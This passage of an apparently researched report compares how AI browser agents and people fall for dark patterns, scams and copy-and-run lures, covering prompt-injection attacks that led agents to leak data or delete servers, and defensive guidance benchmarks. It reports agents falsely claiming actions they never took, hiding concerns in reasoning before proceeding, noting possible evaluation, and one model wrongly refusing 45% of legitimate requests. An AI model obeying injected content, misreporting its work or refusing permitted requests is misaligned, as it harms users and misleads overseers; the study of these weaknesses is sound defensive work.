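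| Agents that fell for it | 59.6% to 78.5% (generated), 55.0% to 71.4% (real) | 31.7% to 37.6% | From none of 16 tasks to at least six |

### Why the results for agents differ

People did about equally well in all three studies, so the studies disagree about the agents, most sharply on social proof. On the generated sites in *DECEPTICON*, social proof worked on agents in 60.0% to 94.1% of cases and on people in 17.7%. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it worked on agents in 6% to 7% of cases and on people in 9%. All six agents tested by Tang and colleagues avoided it. Both of the larger studies tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of models can't explain the gap between their results.

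One likely explanation is that the claim was relevant to the agent's task in one study but not in the other. A *DECEPTICON* task asked the agent to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular one before it sold out. An agent could take that message as a clue to which product was best, and in one run Gemini 2.5 Flash did so. Guo and colleagues' example of social proof promoted a free trial that the user hadn't asked for, so an agent could decline it and carry on with the task. This explanation would fit the earlier evidence that agents are most vulnerable when a harmful step looks like part of their job, but nobody has tested it by putting the same claim into both kinds of task.

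The software around the model may matter too. The four agents with the highest rates in *DECEPTICON* used a simple framework adapted from an earlier project, while the one with the lowest rate used Browser Use. Three of Guo and colleagues' five agents also ran on Browser Use. *DECEPTICON* suggests that the model matters more than the framework, but it doesn't test the same model in both.

The counting rules also differ, which makes the disagreement harder to explain. An agent that gets stuck before it reaches the trap avoids it by accident. Guo and colleagues excluded such runs, while *DECEPTICON* counted them as runs in which the dark pattern failed. In a smaller test of about 60 tasks, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents fell for the *DECEPTICON* designs in 41.7% and 46.6% of runs, but they also failed outright in 38.3% and 27.6%. Excluding those failures raises the rates to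 about 68% and 64%, even further above the 36.3% and 37.6% that Guo and colleagues found for agents from the same two companies.

AI systems also helped to build the *DECEPTICON* tasks, so the process could have favoured designs that work on agents. A language model wrote the dark patterns for the generated sites, and an agent then tried each task. The researchers could have used the agent's results to make the next version harder, but they stopped after one round to avoid tuning the designs to that agent. Human reviewers then rejected almost 70% of the candidates. Agents also did far worse than people on the real websites, whose designs were made for human visitors, so the way the researchers generated the tasks can't be the main reason for the gap.

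People and agents both had the most trouble with designs that work by going unnoticed. In Guo and colleagues' tests, people fell for hidden information in 82% of cases and agents in 85% to 92%. People fell for pre-ticked boxes in 56% of cases and agents in 63% to 87%. In *DECEPTICON*, people did worst on patterns that quietly added costs or products, falling for 54.5% of them. The o3 agent fell for slightly fewer of these, 50.0%.

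What an agent can observe also affects which tricks work on it. In Guo and colleagues' study, some pop-up adverts had a close button that was hard to see. Agents that worked only from screenshots fell for 34.5% of the pop-ups, compared with 13.8% for people and at most 7% for agents that also read the page's code. When adverts were disguised as ordinary buttons, two of the three code-reading agents did much worse than the screenshot agents. Their software had outlined the button for the model but left the small "Advertisement" label outside the outline. Differences like these among agents can be larger than the average difference between agents and people, so a single rate for all agents can be misleading.

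### People supervising an agent

Tang and colleagues also tested whether people and agents do better together. Each participant did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. To avoid long waits, participants watched recordings of Operator. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and participants who disagreed with what the agent was doing could skip the rest of the task.

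On average across the 16 tasks, the share of people who avoided the dark pattern rose from about 72% when they worked alone to about 85% when they acted as supervisors. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. On a page that made registration look compulsory, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%.

Most of the remaining failures came from tasks on which Operator had asked for help. When the researchers first tested Operator alone, it paused to ask on five tasks. Supervisors did worst on those five, with between 25% and 82% avoiding the pattern, compared with at least 90% on the other 11. When an agent stops to ask, its safety therefore depends on the person's answer.

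Supervisors often did well without noticing the trick. They ended some tasks because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose and missed the manipulative claims attached to others, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. The display made this worse because people had to watch both the agent's written plan and its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two.

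Participants saw a recording of the agent, so they couldn't correct it halfway through a task as they could with a live one. They also knew the money and personal details weren't theirs. The results are therefore better evidence of what supervisors overlook than of how often supervision would prevent real harm.

### Comparing rates from separate studies

Without a matched test, a rate for agents from one study can't be compared with a rate for people from another. A dispute over TrickyArena, the set of test websites built by Ersoy and colleagues, shows why. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 security conference complained that its 41% average for agents had no human baseline. They wrote that the problem would be less concerning if people fell for the same designs about as often.

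Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a human baseline would help, but left it to future work. They said earlier studies had established that people are vulnerable to dark patterns, but had used different designs, websites and situations, so the rates could not be compared directly with those in their own study. A proper baseline would need participants who matched the general population in age, education and internet use, and an experiment that didn't make them unusually suspicious.

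Their reply also means that TrickyArena's 41% can't be compared with the 31% for people in *DECEPTICON*. The ErrTraffic dashboard's 58.8% can't be compared with the 67.5% that Wu and colleagues measured for AgentBait either, because the two figures are rates of different actions.

The 70% and 31% from *DECEPTICON* come from the same tasks, but other researchers have begun to repeat them as a general fact. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, cite them as evidence that deceptive designs mislead agents far more often than people. Such a rate can depend heavily on the agent's competence. In their own tests without added protection, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B fell for the deception in only 2.0% of 200 tasks, mainly because it could hardly use the websites, and it completed just 6.5% of the tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 43.5% and fell for the deception in 23.5%.

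### Larger and newer models

Competence also explains part of the finding in *DECEPTICON* that more capable models are easier to manipulate, because larger models more often get far enough into a task to encounter the dark pattern. The paper compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The smallest fell for the dark patterns in about 40% of runs and the largest in 73.7%. But the largest completed the user's task in 38.6% of runs, and the smallest in only 11.7%. In at least 44% of its runs, the smallest neither completed the task nor triggered the dark pattern.

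More reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was fooled about 38% of the time with a small reasoning allowance and 71.2% with a large one. Its completion rate also rose, from 16.4% to 26.9%. The air fryer task suggests that reasoning can also directly lead a model into the trap. With the small allowance, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another product, but with the large one, it closed the pop-up, later reasoned that the promotion might point to a worthwhile product, and bought it. The level of reasoning made little difference for o3.

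No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between people and agents on newer models. The closest follow-up, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), tested only agents. The agents shopped in nine simulated marketplaces for the one product that best met a user's stated requirements. In half of the runs, the marketplace steered buyers towards other products with sponsored listings, fees revealed late, countdowns and similar techniques, while the catalogue and the facts about each product stayed the same. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% with it.

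More reasoning helped in the simulated general store. With steering switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. Newer models also did better. GPT-4o and GPT-5, which *DECEPTICON* had tested, never found the best product under steering, at least with little reasoning. The trend reported in *DECEPTICON* therefore doesn't hold for every kind of manipulation or for later models.

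The newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still failed when Li and colleagues enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages. With a lot of reasoning, its success rate fell from 90.0% without steering to zero with it. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Many people might stop there too, but the study had no human participants, so we can't tell whether the agent did worse than a shopper would. The marketplaces also didn't lie to the agent about any product, so the study measures resistance to steering more than resistance to fraud.

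### From an unwanted click to a system command

Even a reliable comparison of agents and people on dark patterns might not apply to copy-and-run scams. *DECEPTICON* excludes phishing and malware from its definition of a dark pattern because they come from outside the website's design.

The most important difference is that a copy-and-run lure works only if the target acts. Boxes ticked in advance and hidden information, which were among the designs that worked best on both people and agents, succeed when the target does nothing or never looks. High success rates for designs that rely on inattention are therefore weak evidence of how often either group would run a command.

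The closest match is the type of dark pattern that researchers call forced action, in which a page makes an unwanted step look like a condition for going on. A fake human check does much the same. Results for this type vary widely:

- On the generated sites in *DECEPTICON*, people took the unwanted step in 33.8% of cases and agents in 45.5% to 72.2%. On the real sites, people took it in 46.2%.
- Guo and colleagues used pages that seemed to require an app download. People complied in 8.3% of cases and agents in 8.3% to 17.1%.
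- When Tang and colleagues made registration look compulsory, 60% of people working alone complied. Operator stopped to ask the user.

The rate for people alone runs from 8% to 60%, depending on the request and how it was presented. Participants told Tang and colleagues that they saw creating an account as normal practice. Pasting a command is less familiar to most people than to an agent that works in a terminal, so the gap between people and agents could be wider than for dark patterns. It could also be narrower, or even reversed, if models have learned to recognise malicious commands, because a ticked box has no comparable warning signs.

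Agents' instructions could affect their results as much as their susceptibility does. The simple framework used for four of the *DECEPTICON* agents included an instruction to exit immediately on meeting a CAPTCHA. An agent that followed it would leave a fake human-check page before reaching the command, so the attack success rate against it would be close to zero, even if the same model was easy to deceive in other ways.

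People and agents may also differ in the clues they use. A strange web address may make a person suspicious, but it made little difference to GLM-4.5V, an open model, in a small additional test in *DECEPTICON*. The model fell for 66.7% of the designs when told that the site had an ordinary shopping address, and 65.0% when told that the address openly announced an intention to trick visitors. *DECEPTICON* didn't repeat this test with people or with its stronger agents.

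Finally, all the agents in the three matched studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced. People change more slowly, so the human results may stay useful longer. No matched study compares current models with people on dark patterns or copy-and-run lures.

### Rate per encounter and total harm

Even if agents turned out to be harder to fool than people, they could still run more malicious commands in total, because compliance is only one of three factors in the formula for harm given earlier.

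The example below multiplies all three, using invented figures for a company of 1,000 employees who each have an agent that browses for them.

| Illustrative figures for one year | Employees | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a lure | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share able to run commands | 95% | 40% |
| Compliance rate per encounter | 5% | 2% |
| Malicious commands run | 95 | 160 |

The agents comply less than half as often as the employees, but they run more malicious commands because they meet ten times as many lures. If the company gave only 10% of its agents a terminal, their total would fall to 40 commands. If 40% still had one, the agents would match the employees' total when they met about 11,900 lures a year, or roughly 12 per agent.

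Nobody has published the real figures. Agents can visit far more pages than a person, but some lures hide from automated visitors, so an agent may encounter fewer per page. Agents may also take over browsing that employees would otherwise have done, so employees would encounter fewer lures. The totals also treat every command as equally harmful.

A total also hides how the incidents are spread over time. Employees differ in experience and attention, so a lure that fools one may not fool the next. A company's agents may all run on the same model, and a lure that works on one is then more likely to work on the others. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when all the agents fail or succeed together. If a lure reaches n agents and each has a probability p of complying, the variance in the number that comply is:

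n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Suppose, for illustration, that a lure reaches 100 agents and each has a 2% chance of complying. The expected number of failures is two, whatever the correlation between their failures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4, and the chance of ten or more failures is far below one in a thousand. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 4.6, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 14. With a correlation of 1, 98% of lures would fool no agents and the other 2% would fool all 100.

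Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Guardio's tests of the Comet browser had different outcomes with the same request and fake shop, so agents that share a model don't always fail together. But Li and colleagues' 50 runs with the large catalogue all ended in the same mistake. People's failures aren't fully independent either, since colleagues may share the same habits and security training. No study has measured how correlated failures on copy-and-run lures are among agents or among people.

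Having one agent check another also helps less when both share the same weakness. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tested two agents with a message claiming that their owners' accounts had been compromised. Both treated it as social engineering and refused to comply. But both checked the sender's identity in the same flawed way, through platforms that an attacker might have taken over. The researchers warn that the agents' agreement could make a failure worse, because neither seriously considered that the message might be true.

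## Whether newer models recognise and refuse such lures

In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, newer models mostly fall for fewer attacks than older ones, as we would expect if training can remove the weakness. Some attack success rates fell sharply during 2026. But those tests measure whether an agent obeys instructions planted in what it reads, and a copy-and-run lure may also work by deceiving the agent. Newer agents still fall for some ordinary scams, sometimes after describing the danger.

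### Attack rates for Claude models

Developers publish such rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude models and come from several tests, so they don't form a single trend.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Chrome extension | 100 per environment | Extension as launched | 1% of attacks |
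| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Computer use | 1 | Not given | 0.43% |
| Mythos Preview | Browser | Not given | Off | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser | Not given | Not given | 0% of 129 scenarios |

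Anthropic's 2025 test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. The attacker succeeded in 1% of all the attacks the model encountered, a figure that OwnYourAI reproduces. This isn't the chance that a persistent attacker would get through at least once.

Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the setting, according to results VentureBeat took from the model's system card. No attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but more than one in six succeeded at the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. Even with safeguards, which are protections added around the model, the attack success rate was above half after 200 attempts.

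Two months later, Mythos Preview's single-attempt rate for computer use was about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview model card. But Anthropic reported in June that the newer Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, so it did worse than one of its predecessors.

Anthropic then reported that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but a model that fell for 2.3% of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of resisting all 129. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

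Some other developers' models lag behind. The ART benchmark compared 14 models in spring 2026. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% of the time against Google's Gemini models.

### Repeated attempts and missing lures

The number of attempts can change a rate completely. If each attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

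P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Single attack attempts against Mythos Preview on ART succeeded 0.6% of the time. By this formula, the rate would rise to about 45% after 100 attempts, but the reported figure is 4.8%. The outcomes of different attempts must therefore be closely related. A model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist similar versions, and some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

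The operator of a lure on a hacked website can test many versions in private and publish only the one that works. Each visiting agent usually meets the lure only once, but any agent running the model used in testing would meet a version chosen to beat that model. The rate for many attempts would then be a better guide than the single-attempt rate.

None of these rates covers copy-and-run lures separately. The contents list of Anthropic's June 2026 card has headings for a public bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use, but none for such lures. The closest evidence on a more recent Claude model is Trend Micro's test of malicious OpenClaw skills, in which Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped.

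System cards also report how often models refuse harmful requests from their own users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. That is weak evidence of how these models respond to lures, because a user whose agent lands on a fake "verify you are human" page hasn't asked for anything harmful.

### Demonstrations on five browser agents

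In August 2026, the month after Opus 5's perfect browser score, the security company Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Each began with ordinary content, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link on social media. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes the outcomes:

- Claude in Chrome leaked a Gmail inbox, shared the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker and enabled the takeover of several accounts.
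- Perplexity's Comet gave up the contents of a password manager and, in another demonstration, control of the computer.
- ChatGPT Atlas sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts and got Amazon's shopping assistant to place an order for delivery to the attacker.
- Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers in the user's cloud account.
- Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser corrupted a database.

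In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) calls this kind of attack "the evolution of ClickFix", aimed at agents instead of people. The comparison is loose because, according to Zenity, the attacks rely on instructions hidden in ordinary content. They are therefore prompt injection and would not fool a person reading the same page.

Being confined to the browser may protect an agent from copy-and-run lures less than it seems to. A browser agent should have nowhere to run a command, but CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity reached developer tools on the user's own machine through Comet, Gemini and Edge.

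According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Zenity reported its Claude findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classed them as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. SecurityWeek described both sets of findings as still unpatched in August. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity got around the fix twice, Notebookcheck reports. Some companies told Zenity that the behaviour was intended.

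Zenity's results are consistent with the falling rates, because a benchmark measures how many attacks from a set succeed, whereas a demonstration needs only one success and the researcher can keep adjusting the attack until it works. Zenity also reported its Claude findings months before Opus 5 appeared, and SecurityWeek doesn't say which model versions Zenity attacked or how often each attack failed. The demonstrations show that real products remained vulnerable to a determined attacker while test scores were improving. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks.

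Bargury objects that browser makers rely mainly on safety training to contain these attacks. His company has a commercial interest in making this argument, but OpenAI also doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

### Scams by conversation and email

An agent that ignores planted instructions may still believe a plausible story. He and colleagues tested agents against their simulated scammer, which used only deception in one condition and added direct commands in the other. The table shows the results on the 160 Chinese-language tasks and how often each agent checked suspicious claims in the deception-only condition.

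| Model | Scam success, deception only | Scam success, with added commands | Suspicious claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 11.5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 15.1% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% |
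| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | 6.7% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% |

A newer model may resist injected commands better than its predecessor without resisting deception any better. With added commands, the scammer succeeded on 68 tasks against OpenAI's GPT-6 and 110 against the older GPT-5.4. With deception alone, the counts were 27 and 29, which is no real difference. This is only one pair of models, but it fits He and colleagues' view that resisting injected commands and resisting deception are separate abilities.

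Careful checking doesn't explain the scammer's low success rates against some models. DeepSeek V4 checked suspicious claims more often than any other model, yet the scammer succeeded against it on three-quarters of the tasks. GPT-6 checked few claims, and He and colleagues conclude that it resisted through general caution. Such caution can also lead models to refuse legitimate requests, and GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 45.0% of those from real contacts.

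The agents' own accounts of what they did were also unreliable. Across the 160 tasks, Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done something it hadn't, and GPT-6 did so 54 times. One agent said it had called the police when it had used no tool. A user who read only the messages might think the agent had dealt with the scam.

The scammer's success rate against some models differed greatly between the Chinese and English tasks. Against GPT-5.4 it was 18.1% in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while against Gemini 3.1 it was 52.5% in Chinese and 38.8% in English. He and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, with different apps and social settings, so language alone may not explain the change, and a model's rate on one set of scams does not reliably predict its rate on another.

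*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes four phishing tests on an OpenClaw agent with a mailbox full of invented business data. Varonis ran the agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with and without instructions to beware of phishing and verify senders.

The agent failed the two tests that looked like everyday office requests, even with the safety instructions. It sent passwords and access keys to a supposed team leader who wrote from an outside address about an urgent technical problem. It also sent details of 247 companies to a supposed colleague who asked for customer records to finish a presentation.

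The agent did better when the attack had technical warning signs. In one test, a malicious app asked for access to the user's Google account, and the agent inspected the request, visited the address behind it and stopped. The other test used a fake gift-card page. Without safety instructions, the agent entered made-up details and recognised the scam only after the page rejected them. With the instructions, it blocked the scam at once.

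Varonis concludes that agents are better than many people at spotting fake pages and worse at judging whether a request makes sense. But the company tested no people and doesn't say how many times it ran each test. A copy-and-run lure involves both abilities, since the request looks routine but a technically skilled agent could inspect the command.

### Noticing a scam and going ahead

Recognising a scam helps only if the agent then stops. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They built 91 scam websites, plus ten harmless ones for comparison. They sent each agent to the scam sites with a fictional user's personal details, including a payment card, a password and a US social security number.

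The researchers ran about 7,500 sessions under four sets of instructions, ranging from no privacy guidance to a request to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe. Before the runs began, they recorded their main predictions and what would disprove them. Without guidance, agents sent critical details to the scammer in 54.5% of sessions with Haiku 4.5 and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. The agents leaked no critical details on the harmless sites.

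The most widely reported result comes from the sessions with the strongest instructions. Agents still sent critical details in 35.9% of the sessions where they had voiced suspicion of the site, compared with 66.1% of those where they hadn't. Roy and colleagues used a separate language model to confirm whether each agent had voiced suspicion.

Across all the sessions with those instructions, agents leaked critical details in 49.4%. If the three percentages cover the same sessions, they also show how often agents became suspicious. With f as the share of sessions in which the agent voiced suspicion:

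35.9f + 66.1(1 − f) = 49.4

This gives f ≈ 0.55, meaning that agents voiced suspicion in about 55% of the sessions. Those sessions accounted for about 40% of the leaks, so a monitor that stepped in only when an agent voiced suspicion would have missed most of the leaks.

The 30.2-point gap doesn't prove that suspicion prevented leaks, because the researchers didn't control which agents became suspicious. Obvious scams may have made agents more suspicious and also given them other reasons to stop. The gap appeared with all four models, so differences between the models can't fully explain it, but differences between the websites might. To test causation, researchers would have to make a random selection of agents suspicious, for instance by telling half of them that a site was fraudulent.

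In one session, Llama 4 Scout submitted a social security number and card details before saying that it strongly suspected a scam. If the 35.9% includes many sessions like that one, it overstates how often agents knowingly went ahead.

Other parts of the study do support causal conclusions, because many of the websites came in pairs that differed in a single feature. Any difference in leaks within a pair should come from that feature. Adding urgency lowered the leak rate by 4.1 percentage points, and switching injected instructions between visible and hidden changed it by only 1.7 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. This adds to the evidence that urgency has little effect on agents.

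All four models date from 2025 or early 2026, and three are smaller versions of their developers' main models. Wu and colleagues tested newer models in ScamWorld, the November 2026 study of rebuilt scam websites. They gave agents ordinary tasks on the sites, then asked them in separate runs whether each site was a scam.

| Model | Deceived during a task | Recognised the scam when asked |
|---|---|---|
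| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% |

Models that were better at recognising scams weren't reliably safer. Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest scams when asked, yet it fell for about half as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When asked directly, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. The question directs a model's attention to fraud, so the model may have missed the same signs while working. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* describes a similar gap between recognising phishing pages and avoiding them.

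However, in 220 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded (45%), the agent named a specific risk before taking the harmful step. One agent questioned a rental deposit payable to a private individual and then paid it. In 164 of those 220 runs, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in any of its messages, so a user or monitor reading only the messages would have seen no warning.

Whether an agent stopped after voicing concern depended heavily on what the site was designed to obtain. Agents went ahead with a payment in 328 of 1,433 such runs (23%), but handed over login details, card details or wallet access in only 3 of 360 (under 1%). This result is much better than what Roy and colleagues found for personal data. Newer training may be part of the reason, but the websites and tasks also differed.

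The models may also have behaved more carefully because they recognised a possible test. In 70% of its runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned that it might be under evaluation. When Wu and colleagues removed every run that mentioned an evaluation, no model's rate changed by more than 8 percentage points.

The contrast between payments and passwords fits the results in AgentBait, where an older model was much better at protecting private data than at resisting other harmful steps. The command in a copy-and-run lure is not a request for money or data. Nobody has tested whether a newer agent that becomes suspicious of such a command would refuse it as firmly as a request for a password, or run it as readily as some agents paid the deposit.

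## Whether training and warnings carry over from people to agents

Two large trials suggest that training staff to spot scams does little good. Agents are easier to teach, because a developer can add written guidance to their instructions. In one test, such guidance prevented most of the harmful actions, but the test included no copy-and-run lures.

### Phishing training for people

The larger trial took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one email a month from a set of ten. Control group members who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, the link led to a training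 page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general tips or advice about that particular email.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.82% of recipients clicking on a request to update an Outlook password and 30.80% on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The vacation email's click rate was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

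The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference either. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

This is partly because few people took in the training pages. Only those who clicked on an email saw one, and more than half of the visits lasted less than 10 seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish such training may already be more careful.

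According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, the researchers would rather organisations invested in two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Neither would stop someone from running a malicious command, because a copy-and-run lure doesn't need the victim to type a password.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the test at a US financial technology company with 12,511 employees. Some watched video lectures, some also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training beforehand. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

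The control group had only 462 members, because the company had to train nearly everyone to meet its legal obligations. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is therefore fairly wide:

1.96 × √(0.098 × 0.902/462 + 0.105 × 0.895/12,049) ≈ 0.028

The margin of 2.8 percentage points is larger than the benefit measured in San Diego, so the second trial could have missed a benefit that small. Its result still makes a large benefit unlikely.

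Rozema and Davis also graded each email's difficulty on a scale from the US standards agency NIST. An email counts as harder if it has fewer warning signs and its story fits the recipient's work better. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. This resembles the finding that agents are more likely to take a harmful step when it seems to be part of their task. However, the scale combines fit with a lack of warning signs, so the rise can't be attributed to fit alone.

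Both trials measured clicks on phishing links. Training might work better against a copy-and-run lure, because its extra steps give people more chances to remember what they learned. Microsoft recommends teaching staff to recognise these lures, but no trial appears to have tested whether that works.

### Written guidance for agents

For an agent, the closest equivalent to a security course is a written safety instruction included with every task. In February 2026, 1Password, which makes a password manager, published a test of such instructions called SCAM (Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure). *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 simulated workplace tasks, most of which contain a trap. The agents could use simulated email, web browsing, a password vault and web forms.

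Eight models attempted every task three times without the guidance and three times with it. The guidance, about 1,200 words on how to think about threats, doesn't mention any of the test tasks. Models scored highest if they warned the user and refused the dangerous step, lower if they warned and then complied, and lowest if they complied without noticing anything.

| Model | Safety score without guidance | Safety score with guidance |
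|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% |

Critical failures, such as giving a password to an attacker, fell from 287 to 10. Each total covers 720 attempts, so if no attempt included more than one such failure, the rate fell from about 40% to 1.4%. (The post's introduction gives totals of 65 and 2 for six models, which don't match its full results.)

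The guidance also made the models check for danger earlier. In one task, a link to a shared document led to a fake Microsoft login page. Without the guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 opened the page and submitted the user's real password before pointing out that the address was fake. With the guidance, which includes a rule to examine web addresses before opening them, the model flagged the link while still summarising the inbox. The average score on this task rose from 13% to 100%.

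A task with no suspicious link was harder. A user asked the agent to forward meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contained passwords. Without guidance, all eight models forwarded the notes in every run. With guidance, six models caught the problem every time, but GPT-4.1 Mini missed it in one of three runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it in all of them.

These improvements are far larger than the 1.7 points in San Diego, but they don't show that agents learn better than people. The agents had the guidance available during each task, while the employees had to remember a page they had seen weeks earlier, often for a few seconds. Ho and colleagues discuss an earlier trial in which trained employees did no better than colleagues who had only received emails warning of the consequences of another mistake. If most of the benefit comes from being reminded, agents have a built-in advantage.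 A fair comparison would let employees see the same 1,200 words while they read their email.

The guidance may not work as well elsewhere. 1Password wrote both the guidance and the test, and some rules closely match the mistakes the tasks invite. One rule, for example, tells the model to read content before sharing it. Meller calls the results preliminary and acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out real browsers and attacks that develop over long conversations. The post gives no rate of false alarms, so it is unclear whether the guidance also led models to refuse genuine requests. The tools it lists don't include a terminal, and all eight models now have successors.

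Other tests of safety instructions have had mixed results. In He and colleagues' study, an instruction almost entirely stopped a simulated scammer from succeeding against GPT-5.4. But agents given Roy and colleagues' strongest instructions still leaked critical details in about half of the sessions, and Wu and colleagues found that the cautionary prompts in the frameworks they tested did little good.

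The wording of an agent's other instructions may explain some of this variation. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI email assistants under different standing instructions. GPT-4o mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. An employer who tells an agent to work quickly could therefore undo much of the effect of a safety instruction. The paper also warns that instructions tuned to a benchmark can look almost perfect because they exploit its regularities. The scores above 94% in SCAM should therefore be treated with caution, even though its guidance mentions none of the tasks.

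Developers can also train a model on examples, which is more like the exercises employees do. Zhang and colleagues train a separate evaluator to judge an agent's clicks. They mark the correct place to click on a screenshot and any deceptive one, then generate examples of good, deceptive and irrelevant clicks. Such an evaluator might catch a click on a fake human check, but it would miss the later steps of a copy-and-run lure unless its training also covered what agents do in a terminal.

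### The rule against pasting commands

Public advice on ClickFix often amounts to one rule. CyberGuy's *CAPTCHAgeddon signals a dangerous shift* tells readers to stop if a site asks them to paste a command into a terminal, because "Legitimate services will never ask you to do this."

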